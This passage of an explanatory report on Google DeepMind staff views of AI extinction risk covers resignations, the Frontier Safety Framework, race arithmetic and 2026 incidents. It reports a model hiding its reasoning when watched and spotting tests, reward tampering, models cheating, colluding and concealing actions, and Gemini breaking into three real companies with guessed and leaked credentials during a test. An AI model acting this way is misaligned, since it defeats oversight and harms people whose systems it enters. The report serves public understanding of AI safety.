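Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called the paper an admirable effort but said much more was needed, because companies were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the paper because she thought general AI was too loosely defined to evaluate scientifically.

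Khlaaf's objection is a good one to predicting a date for general AI. It matters less for the safety measures, since engineers can restrict and monitor a system without agreeing on whether it counts as general AI. Aguirre's objection is harder to answer. The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should try to train a system to have the right goals, and they should also supervise it closely enough to prevent serious harm if the training fails. Shah told Wiblin that, in the medium term, DeepMind would probably base its case that its Gemini models were safe from misalignment on supervision, at least when the company used them internally. Supervision works only if people, or other AI systems they trust, can tell what a model is doing.

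### The window that may be closing

One way to detect whether a model is planning to deceive someone is to read its reasoning. Before answering a hard question, a modern model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, and the plan may appear there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025). Legg, Krakovna and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind signed the paper, as did Mark Chen and David Farhi of OpenAI.

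In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that the opportunity would last four to five more years, although many people feared it would disappear within one or two. The person who reposted the transcript as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* disagreed with him about how long the opportunity would last and how hard alignment is.

Nine months later Shah and Dragan published *The case for reasoning transparency*, which the DeepMind Institute released at its launch. The institute summarises the essay as an argument for preserving people's ability to watch for scheming and deception. According to ifeng, Shah and Dragan saw a "worrying decline" in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They feared that competition would weaken companies' incentive to be more transparent, and thought regulation could help.

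DeepMind's safety researchers think models can become more capable without becoming less transparent. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that they suggest limiting a model's "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation it can do without leaving a readable trace. To take an invented example, suppose a model can do 100 steps in sequence each time it produces a word, and a plan requires 1,000. The model has to write at least ten words to complete the plan, and a monitor can read them. If engineers redesign the model so that it can run its internal numbers back through the network twenty times before writing anything, it can do 2,000 steps, enough to complete the plan without writing a word.

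Even with a low limit, a model might write something misleading, and a harmful act that takes only 50 steps would leave no trace under either design. But a takeover would presumably need long and complicated plans, and the limit makes those harder to hide. Shah and Dragan would also let developers use a less transparent design if they could show that it was just as easy to monitor.

They work for one of OpenAI's main competitors and criticised OpenAI's newest model in an essay for their employer's new institute, so it is fair to wonder about their motives. But other people have raised the same concern. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading, and that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. In its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*,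 Redwood Research adopts DeepMind's measure and asks all AI companies to report it regularly, with outside verification. That would include Google's figure for Gemini.

The essay suggests that Shah was too optimistic. His case for expecting to survive relied on people noticing problems early, and one of their best ways to do that, reading a model's reasoning, was already getting worse. The essay doesn't refute his forecast of how long reasoning will stay readable, because the decline was in only one company's model, and his median of four to five years already implied an even chance that readable reasoning would end sooner.

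### Can someone consistently hold the middle position?

Shah, Krakovna and, in 2025, Turner all thought that AI could plausibly kill everyone but probably wouldn't. To be nearly certain of extinction, as Yudkowsky is, someone must believe that nearly every way of avoiding it will fail, and the eight respondents thought that several might work. To dismiss the risk, someone must be confident that at least one step of the argument fails, and the respondents weren't confident of that either. The middle position requires less certainty than the other two, but it covers such a wide range of probabilities that two people who hold it may want quite different policies.

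Shah said in 2023 that nobody had a compelling argument either way, which doesn't fit easily with his view that catastrophe is unlikely. Ignorance alone would justify a middling probability, so he needs evidence for a low one. He has some, but much of it describes AI as it was in 2025, when training tasks were short and reasoning was still readable. Companies can change both, and they have commercial reasons to do so, because customers will pay for systems that can work alone for months. If they do, Shah ought to become more worried, even if nobody gives him a better argument.

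Learning from mistakes poses a similar difficulty. All four people who commented on Yudkowsky's claim about a first critical try mostly agreed with it, although two called it misleading. Two members of the team also pointed out that researchers can create and study harmless examples of dangerous behaviour in advance. This is sensible, but it works only if the examples resemble the real danger closely enough, and nobody can check that beforehand.

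Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, has moved far from this position. Three of the comments in the 2022 poll cite his objections to Yudkowsky. In lectures from November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Like Shah, he thinks training produces models that want high scores. He concludes that they will increasingly cheat, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

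Christiano may also have become less confident that change will be gradual. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) who had recently spoken to him reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, by his own definition. The report is second-hand, but it matters because Shah's optimism depends on change being gradual. The faster AI improves, the less time people will have between the first clear warning and a system they can't stop.

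## Individual staff who warned, resigned or disagreed

Most of what the public hears from DeepMind's staff about extinction comes from people who resign, sign a letter or give an interview. Each case is evidence of what one person believed and why. Its relevance to DeepMind depends on details such as whether the person worked there at the time and what they were objecting to, which headlines tend to leave out.

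### Three cases before 2026

In August 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* in AI Magazine. The journal listed DeepMind as an affiliation for Hutter, who had supervised Shane Legg's doctorate. Vice described the paper as a warning from a DeepMind researcher that AI would probably eliminate humanity.

The paper's main example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI agent as its reward. Two theories fit the agent's experience equally well. Its reward could be whatever the box displays or whatever the camera sees. It can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the second theory is right, and the agent's best plan is to control the camera and make sure nobody takes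 the card away. Using a little more energy on defence would always make the card slightly safer, but people need that energy to grow food.

Cohen and his co-authors concluded that a catastrophe was likely, but only if the agent plans far ahead, loses little by experimenting, can beat the people who try to stop it, and does not start out strongly favouring the theory its makers intended. Alexander Turner, who later joined DeepMind, objected to this kind of argument the same year. He argued that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, but a system that learns this way need not want reward, just as a child who learned to share because adults praised her may go on sharing when nobody is watching.

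Google told Vice that Hutter had done the work as a professor at the Australian National University, that DeepMind was not involved, and that the affiliation in the journal was an error. It added that DeepMind's staff held a wide range of views. The paper is therefore evidence of what one staff member was willing to sign, but not that the company endorsed it.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure in 2023 is also easy to mistake for a DeepMind resignation, because he gave notice in the same month that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, where he had worked. Hinton, whose research underlies most of modern AI, told the New York Times that he had once thought machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them at once, which human brains can't do. He said he left so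 that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said that the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and said that confidentiality agreements stopped the people who knew most from speaking. They asked companies to allow criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Eleven of them were from OpenAI, including six who withheld their names. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still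 works there. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer, but that companies trying to build general AI needed to earn the public's trust.

### Nanda, Phuong and the filmed interviews

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In interviews that Palisade Research published in September 2026, he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high. Since 10% was his minimum, quoting it as his best guess may understate how worried he is.

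Nanda stays partly because he believes his work lowers the risk. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that he also doesn't think the companies would stop building these systems if he left. Surely no single researcher's departure would stop them. If Nanda resigned, Google would still train its next model, with one fewer person looking for signs of deception in it. It is harder for an outsider to check whether his work lowers the risk, and he has an interest in believing that it does. He could be wrong if the presence of respected safety researchers made a dangerous project look responsible enough to continue.

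His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to distrust her because the lab pays her, but it is hard to know which way to correct for her bias. Her employer wants its products to look safe, which could lead her to understate the risk. She is paid for safety work, though, which matters only if the products might be unsafe, and that could also give her a reason to overstate it.

Geoffrey Irving gave the most alarming estimate of anyone with a DeepMind connection, comparing humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. He had left DeepMind more than two and a half years earlier, in December 2023, to join the UK's AI Security Institute, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. He also thinks that companies could stop on their own, which few people still inside them say.

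According to SMARTmania, the people who agreed to take part were mainly those who had something to say, and Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. An employee who thought the risk was tiny would have had little reason to give an interview. The series is good evidence that some DeepMind staff are seriously alarmed, but it doesn't show how common that alarm is.

### Two departures in the summer of 2026

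Josh Engels was a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. According to his profile from MATS, a research training programme, he worked on the later stages of training models and tested whether their alignment held up under stress. He left in late August 2026 to join METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes his explanation that there is "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". He didn't know the probability, but thought it high enough to make this the most important problem in the world. "Immense harm" is broader than extinction, so articles that list him among people predicting the end of humanity overstate his claim.

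Engels's main worry was recursive self-improvement. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises his post as saying that a safe version could bring enormous benefits, but that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliable enough for it. He cited reports of models colluding with one another, hacking into companies, concealing what they had done and manipulating people. He didn't find the individual incidents especially dangerous, but he concluded from them that today's systems are not well enough aligned to build their own successors.

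Engels also thought that models were becoming "less aligned over time, not more", according to NDTV's *'Immense Harm In 5 Years'*. That is difficult to establish from incidents, because companies now let models act alone for longer and give them more access to other computers, so the number of incidents could rise even if the models' goals were no worse. At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate, which might help to show whether he was right. He wanted AI development to slow down, though not necessarily stop, and more organisations like METR to check on the companies.

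Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer, worked on safety and alignment at DeepMind from early 2025 until July 2026. On 14 September he wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to avoid this might be running out. He had entered the field in early 2022 and found the progress since then staggering, but thought researchers still understood very little about how to train a system to pursue what people want. He feared that a misaligned superintelligence could escape control, as OpenAI's agents had, and kill or permanently disempower everyone. He was still optimistic that this could be avoided if companies and governments could end the race, according to Wright (2026), *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. He now works for BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that trains people to reduce the risks.

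Press reports that both men quit over AI risk are fair, but the men complained about the whole industry, not a particular failing at DeepMind. Engels had enjoyed his job there. Chughtai left in the month of the attack he cites, so he may have decided to go before he knew about it. Google did not respond to a reporter's question about Chughtai's post, but Cyprus Mail notes that the reporter asked outside business hours.

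Engels and Chughtai had also been gone for weeks before they spoke. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post had over 115 million views by the next day and that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up their value. Engels and Chughtai published their explanations within a week of his post. Neither is likely to have become worried that week, but Coxon had made it easier to speak and had created an audience for anyone who did.

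### Turner and the protest over military contracts

Turner left DeepMind over a military contract, not over the risk of human extinction. *why i left google deepmind* (Turner, 2026) describes his months of trying to stop the contract. He now tells audiences that there is a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years.

Turner began raising objections in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He emailed Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business, but none of them replied. In February the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner expected Google to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. Within a day or two he collected about 250 signatures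 from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Jeff Dean to prevent such a deal. Eighteen people at DeepMind also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it at Turner's request.

Turner then spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal to require human control over each use of force and bar the use of Google's AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and spoke to some of their subordinates, but never received an assessment. In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed a contract anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate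 human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Senior managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign. Afterwards, management defended the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis argued in an interview that the world has become more dangerous, that companies need to work with governments, and that DeepMind still requires a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. Turner replies that weighing each case separately is not a principle, because people commit to a principle beforehand so that they can't talk themselves out of it. Turner gives one side of the story, and he warns readers that they can't verify what he says about private conversations.

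DeepMind staff had made a similar protest before. TIME reported that nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Lila Ibrahim told staff at a meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner protests about present uses of AI and also fears extinction, two concerns that may seem to belong to different camps. He expects DeepMind to rely heavily on reading models' reasoning to show that the models are safe. He thinks no trained overseer would be reading that reasoning on a classified military network, where a misaligned system would also be close to powerful people and weapons. This argument depends partly on his guess that Google installs its models on isolated military computers, but even if that guess is wrong, a secret deployment is harder for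 Google's safety staff to monitor.

Turner's experience is also relevant to whether staff should stay in order to have influence. Hassabis has described trading his old hopes of a legally independent DeepMind for a "seat at the table" at Google. Turner asks what that seat achieved if the company's clearest ethical test produced no binding restriction. This is a strong reason not to expect insiders to stop a contract the company wants. It applies less to Nanda, whose case for staying depends on his research and doesn't require him to win arguments with Pichai.

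Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android phone security. Hundreds of people were willing to sign something, and two of them are known to have resigned. Turner was also disappointed that Dean stayed, since Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. Dean has since decided to leave too, but Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he spoke of having more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries and did not mention weapons.

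### Sceptics with DeepMind connections

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, gave the clearest dismissal of anyone closely connected with the company. In 2023, the year after he left Google, he told MIT Technology Review that talk of existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy, bias and online moderation. He meant that the subject didn't deserve attention, not necessarily that the risk was impossible. In the same month he published *The Coming Wave*, which argues that people might fail to contain AI and synthetic biology, with disastrous results.

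Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who helped to run DeepMind's office in Edmonton until 2023, thinks humans will probably lose control to AI but doubts that this would be a catastrophe. In a talk that year, *AI Succession*, he argued that AI would probably take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than fear or resist it. A survey that asked him only for a probability could easily miss this view.

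Among current staff, Joel Leibo and several DeepMind colleagues come close to saying that the debate is misdirected. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a quilt, they argue that much alignment work assumes reasonable people would eventually agree on one set of values. They think disagreement is permanent and that AI should follow the differing norms of the communities it works in, under many overlapping authorities. If they are right, "aligning AI with human values" is partly the wrong goal. But a system that kills everybody would violate every community's norms, so someone could accept their argument and still fear extinction.

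Other DeepMind researchers study bias, or AI's effects on poorer countries, but their choice of subject doesn't show that they doubt the risk of extinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued at length against prioritising that risk, works for Google outside DeepMind.

### Why nobody can count either side

Researchers who think AI may kill everyone have a stronger reason to speak publicly about the risk than those who think it is negligible, and they can make a career of the concern by joining a safety team. Newspapers also don't report on engineers who stay in their jobs because they aren't worried.

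Differences in willingness to speak can reverse the apparent balance of opinion. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 people, suppose 500 put the risk at 10% or more and 2,000 think it negligible. If one in 50 of the worried people and one in 1,000 of the unworried speak publicly, the public will hear from ten worried employees and two unworried ones, even though the unworried outnumber the worried four to one.

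Employment discourages both groups from speaking. Someone who tells an interviewer that the whole industry ought to stop may keep the job but not get permission for another interview. Someone who calls extinction a fantasy contradicts the statement that Hassabis signed in 2023, and gives critics a reason to say that the company doesn't take safety seriously. Publishing can be difficult as well. Carlini, who left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, writes in *career update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. He worked on security and privacy, so papers on extinction may not face the same obstacles. Even after leaving, he chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so former employees' accounts can also be incomplete.

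Resignations are also a poor measure of how staff view the risk. Axios reports low morale and a "groundswell of pushback" among DeepMind's employees before Hassabis gave up his post. But the researchers who left for rival labs presumably didn't leave because they oppose anyone building general AI, though some may think a rival will build it more safely.

Staff letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) have a different weakness. The signatures give a minimum number of people who accept the wording, but people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. Employers' names can also mislead. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that Google employees have joined public campaigns on AI policy, but most Google employees don't work for DeepMind.

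Staff seem to express both views when they can speak anonymously. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios investigation of those two companies that drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some researchers there were certain that humans would always be able to outsmart and control AI, while others wanted to halt all training of new models. But reporters choose whom to call, so this method can't show what share of staff hold each view either. To find out how DeepMind's staff are divided, someone would have to anonymously survey a random sample of them and report how many refused to answer.

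## How DeepMind has acted on the risk it acknowledges

Nobody has anonymously surveyed DeepMind's staff, but the company has a long record of decisions. If its leaders were sincere when they ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, they need a reason to build general AI at all, and that belief should affect how they build it.

### The case for building it anyway

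The usual reason for building general AI despite the risk is that somebody will build it whatever DeepMind does. If so, it may be better for a careful developer to lead, because it can test its systems for longer, share its safety methods and have more say over the rules. When Mint asked Hassabis what it would take to win, he said winning meant "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely".

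Hassabis also expects enormous benefits. In his July essay, he predicted faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy and perhaps an era in which resources no longer limit human progress. He has more right to such hopes than most people in his industry, because DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and the company gave them to scientists for free.

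The last argument is that stopping alone would change little, since rivals would carry on.

These arguments weaken each other. If others will build general AI anyway, most of its benefits will arrive without DeepMind, which can take credit only for making them come sooner or more safely. And if the race would hardly change if DeepMind left, it is hard to see how DeepMind can do much for safety by staying.

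The claim that others would build general AI was also weaker in 2010, when DeepMind had few competitors. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI five years later partly because they didn't want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build it first. So DeepMind helped create the rivals who are now a reason for it to continue. That is a fair criticism of the founders' original decision, but it doesn't settle what they should do now that the rivals exist.

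Geoffrey Irving, the former DeepMind researcher who compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, thinks the companies could stop without waiting for one another. He is right that they have a choice, since no law requires Google to train another model. A company that gave up so much money by stopping would also get more attention from governments than any essay could. But its rivals might take its customers and researchers and carry on, which Irving's point doesn't rule out.

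Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and called the company reckless, believes that the leaders of these companies have persuaded themselves they are the good guys. This criticism is harder to answer, because the case for taking part depends on the developer being more careful than the others, and the leaders of every laboratory can believe that about their own even though it can't be true of them all.

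### When joining the race makes it safer

Suppose the risk of extinction is 8% if a careful laboratory builds general AI first and 10% if a rival does. If the careful laboratory stays out, the risk is 10%. If it takes part, it has a one-in-four chance of leading, and the risk becomes:

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 10% = 9.5%

In this example, a careful laboratory lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5% by joining the race. With eight billion people alive, that saves 40 million lives on average, which is a strong reason to join. But another competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. If the extra racing adds 0.3 percentage points, the risk is 9.8%, and joining was still right. If it adds 0.7 points, the risk is 10.2%, higher than if the laboratory had stayed out.

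Joining therefore lowers the risk only if:

chance of leading × (risk if a rival leads − risk if the laboratory leads) > risk added by racing

The left side is usually small, because it is a fraction of a difference. A laboratory that could cut the risk from 10% to 5% would reduce the overall risk only if its racing added less than 1.25 percentage points. If a laboratory is wrong to think it is safer, any risk it adds by racing is a net increase. To put Kokotajlo's objection in these terms, suppose four laboratories each believe they are the careful one, and each adds 0.3 points by racing. Each expects to reduce the risk slightly on balance, so all four join. If none of them is safer than the rest, together they raise the risk from 10% to 11.2%.

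Nobody can measure most of these inputs. People can guess at a company's chance of leading by comparing its models with its competitors'. But there are no past cases from which to estimate the two risk figures, and measuring how much racing a company causes would require knowing how fast the others would have gone without it. An executive who wants to join and a critic who objects can therefore each choose reasonable numbers that support their position.

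The example also omits that a laboratory can lower the risk without leading, if its rivals adopt its safety research. And a lead helps only if the laboratory is willing to slow down for safety. A company that is one month ahead and wants six months of extra testing has to let a rival overtake it. In the summer of 2026 Google's flagship model was months late, so Google would first have had to race to catch up.

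The same calculation can include the benefits of general AI. About 60 million people die each year. If general AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save six million people, which would justify up to 0.075 percentage points of extra risk to the eight billion people now alive. If it could prevent half of them, the figure would be nearly 0.4. Getting cures sooner can therefore justify some added risk, but only a little for each year gained, and less for someone who cares about future generations.

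### The promises of 2014

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they tried to keep some control over how Google used their work. *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists three conditions that Google accepted: setting up an independent ethics board, never using the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and leaving the laboratory considerable independence.

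The board met once, so it can't have restrained anybody, and even an active board might have had no power to stop a project. Google never published the members' names and later replaced the board with its AI Principles, a set of rules for the whole company.

The founders' longest effort was to free DeepMind from Google's control. According to 新智元, they spent years negotiating a $5 billion plan to do this, and the investor Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion towards it. DeepMind, Alphabet and outsiders would each have filled three seats on a nine-member board. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks ended in 2021.

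This account needs some caution, because the outlet was repeating other people's reporting and opened with a rumour that Hassabis would soon leave. Its broad outline is consistent with better-documented events, including the Pentagon contract that Alexander Turner failed to stop.

If the outline is right, the founders did more than talk. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) recounts that they also turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg in 2014. Founders who feared what a careless owner might do with general AI would have acted this way, but so would founders who simply wanted to run their own company, and the attempt failed whatever their motive.

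### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Google's main written commitment on severe risks is now Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It defines "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The new version adds "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. The levels that matter most for extinction concern loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI research:

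| Threshold | What a model that reaches it can do | When safeguards must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control | Before outside release or high-risk use inside Google |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | The same |
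| Research automation (critical) | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation (critical) | Help people to cause severe harm | Before outside release |

Google runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is close to a threshold. If a model reaches a critical level, staff have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" then has to accept the safety case before Google puts the model to any of the uses in the table's last column.

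That would stop Google from releasing a model it considered too dangerous, but not necessarily from making the model more powerful. Safeguards on a model's behaviour are never a condition of further development. Security against theft is a condition, but Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This is a large gap for anyone who fears that a system could escape control during training, or that developers could privately use one to build its successor.

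When Google decides whether a model that could help criminals is safe to release, it also considers rivals' models. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if companies keep using it, standards never have to rise. For example, company A could release a poorly protected model, company B could cite it when releasing a slightly better protected one, and A could then cite B's model when releasing its next. Each release would add little risk compared with the one before. Google doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment, which is sensible because a second uncontrollable AI would still be dangerous even if a rival had already released one.

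Google recommends the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND for models that could fully automate AI research, and admits that the results "could be catastrophic" if such a model got into the wrong hands. It adds that the whole industry must adopt this level of security. That is true, but a company could also use it as a reason to wait for others to act.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, calls the new version a meaningful improvement. The reviewer likes the earlier thresholds and the stronger precautions against insiders, but finds the section on governance thin. In the framework, Google does not name who can block a release or explain what happens when its teams disagree, for example if a safety researcher thinks a model is too dangerous and a product manager wants to launch it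 the next day. Google also promises to involve outside experts only "as needed".

### A D for existential safety

Seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Google DeepMind a C overall and a D for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, and the other six companies failed. Google DeepMind had also received a D in the winter 2025 edition, when no company scored higher, The Independent reported.

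The letter grade deserves only modest weight. The institute is a campaign group, and its panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who both accept the risk. Reviewers who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence won't give high marks to companies trying to build it. A panel of sceptics might not have graded existential safety at all. The difference between a D and a D+ also means little when the grade is an average of seven people's judgments.

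The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy". This seems harsh, given that Google DeepMind published a long safety paper in 2025, but the reviewers may have wanted to know what the company would do if the paper's methods weren't ready in time.

One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened theirs too. Reviewers worried that if every company relaxes its rules whenever its competitors do, the industry will race to the bottom, the danger Hassabis warned about at Stanford. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that voluntary rules have begun to weaken before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

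The reviewers also thought the reassuring public statements of Google DeepMind's leaders didn't match its commercial conduct or its position on legislation. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers couldn't consider Hassabis's proposal for a standards body six weeks later, which would count in his favour.

### Gemini enters three companies' systems

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Irregular was testing how well Google's Gemini model could hack. It set the model a task about a fictional company but left internet access open by mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. It also searched the web for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and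 used them to enter two more protected systems.

Google's account is fairly reassuring. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says Gemini did no harm and stopped on its own in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. Anthropic's Claude had carried on in similar circumstances. If Google is right, Gemini's training gave it some tendency to respect other people's property, which is desirable in a model that gets outside its intended boundaries.

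Google doesn't count the episode as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* That is defensible, because Gemini was doing the job people had given it but had the wrong target. Google DeepMind's own safety paper would probably classify this as a mistake. But stopping after entering a system doesn't undo the intrusion, and a more capable model might do serious damage before detecting its error.

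The way the public found out is more troubling. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google informed the three companies and the authorities but did not announce the break-ins publicly. It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said it had no need to disclose them because its safety measures had worked as intended.

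That reason is weak, because others can learn from near misses even when nobody gets hurt, as airlines and regulators routinely do. Google's silence didn't breach the Frontier Safety Framework, under which the company aims to tell governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to the public. But it fits poorly with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's essay on transparency, published the same week. They meant readable reasoning, though, rather than the disclosure of accidents, and may have had no say in how Google handled the test.

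### A pause, if everybody else pauses

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing larger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of Robert Wright's newsletter, he added that he had always hoped the best scientists would work together on the final steps towards general AI, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. But he thought a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

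Wright replied that this was easy to say, since no one expects all the other companies to agree soon. The Future of Life Institute makes the same criticism of the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to go first or defined what would start and end a pause and who would decide.

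"No use" is also too strong. In an interview just before Davos, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could advance, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". If a chip shortage can provide useful time, so could a company that decided to slow down. But a shortage holds back every company, while one that slows down alone loses influence to those that don't. Whether the extra time is worth the lost influence depends on the same unmeasurable quantities as the decision to join.

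Hassabis has worked to bring about the condition he set for a pause. Before publishing his plan for a standards body with the power to coordinate a slowdown, he spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. He also had a practical reason to involve the government because, as Hindustan Times noted in September, nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers would let companies agree among themselves to slow down. These efforts suggest that he was serious about a pause, though a US body could not impose a slowdown on laboratories in China.

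### What conduct reveals about belief

People can keep building general AI while believing it might kill everyone, as the worked example shows. Joining cut the risk by half a point because the careful laboratory's risk was two points below its rival's. The size of the two risks made no difference, so joining would have cut the risk by the same amount if they had been 48% and 50%. Someone who is sure that others will build general AI can therefore go on working despite thinking the danger is enormous, though they might also think it is tiny and work for the money.

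The Frontier Safety Framework is better evidence that DeepMind believes in the risk, though weaker than it used to be. DeepMind was the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such a document, and no law required one at the time. California and the European Union have since introduced obligations for the largest developers, so even a company that didn't believe in the risk would now need a similar document.

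Dropping the commitments to pause doesn't show disbelief in the risk either. An executive who thought the risk was negligible would drop the commitments, but so would one who agreed with Hassabis that pausing alone is useless.

Google's decisions are more revealing when caution would barely have hurt its competitive position. It could have announced the Gemini break-ins in August without delaying any model. It could also name the person who has the power to stop a release. Competition doesn't explain either omission very well, and people who saw the 2026 hacks as warning shots had reason to want both disclosures.

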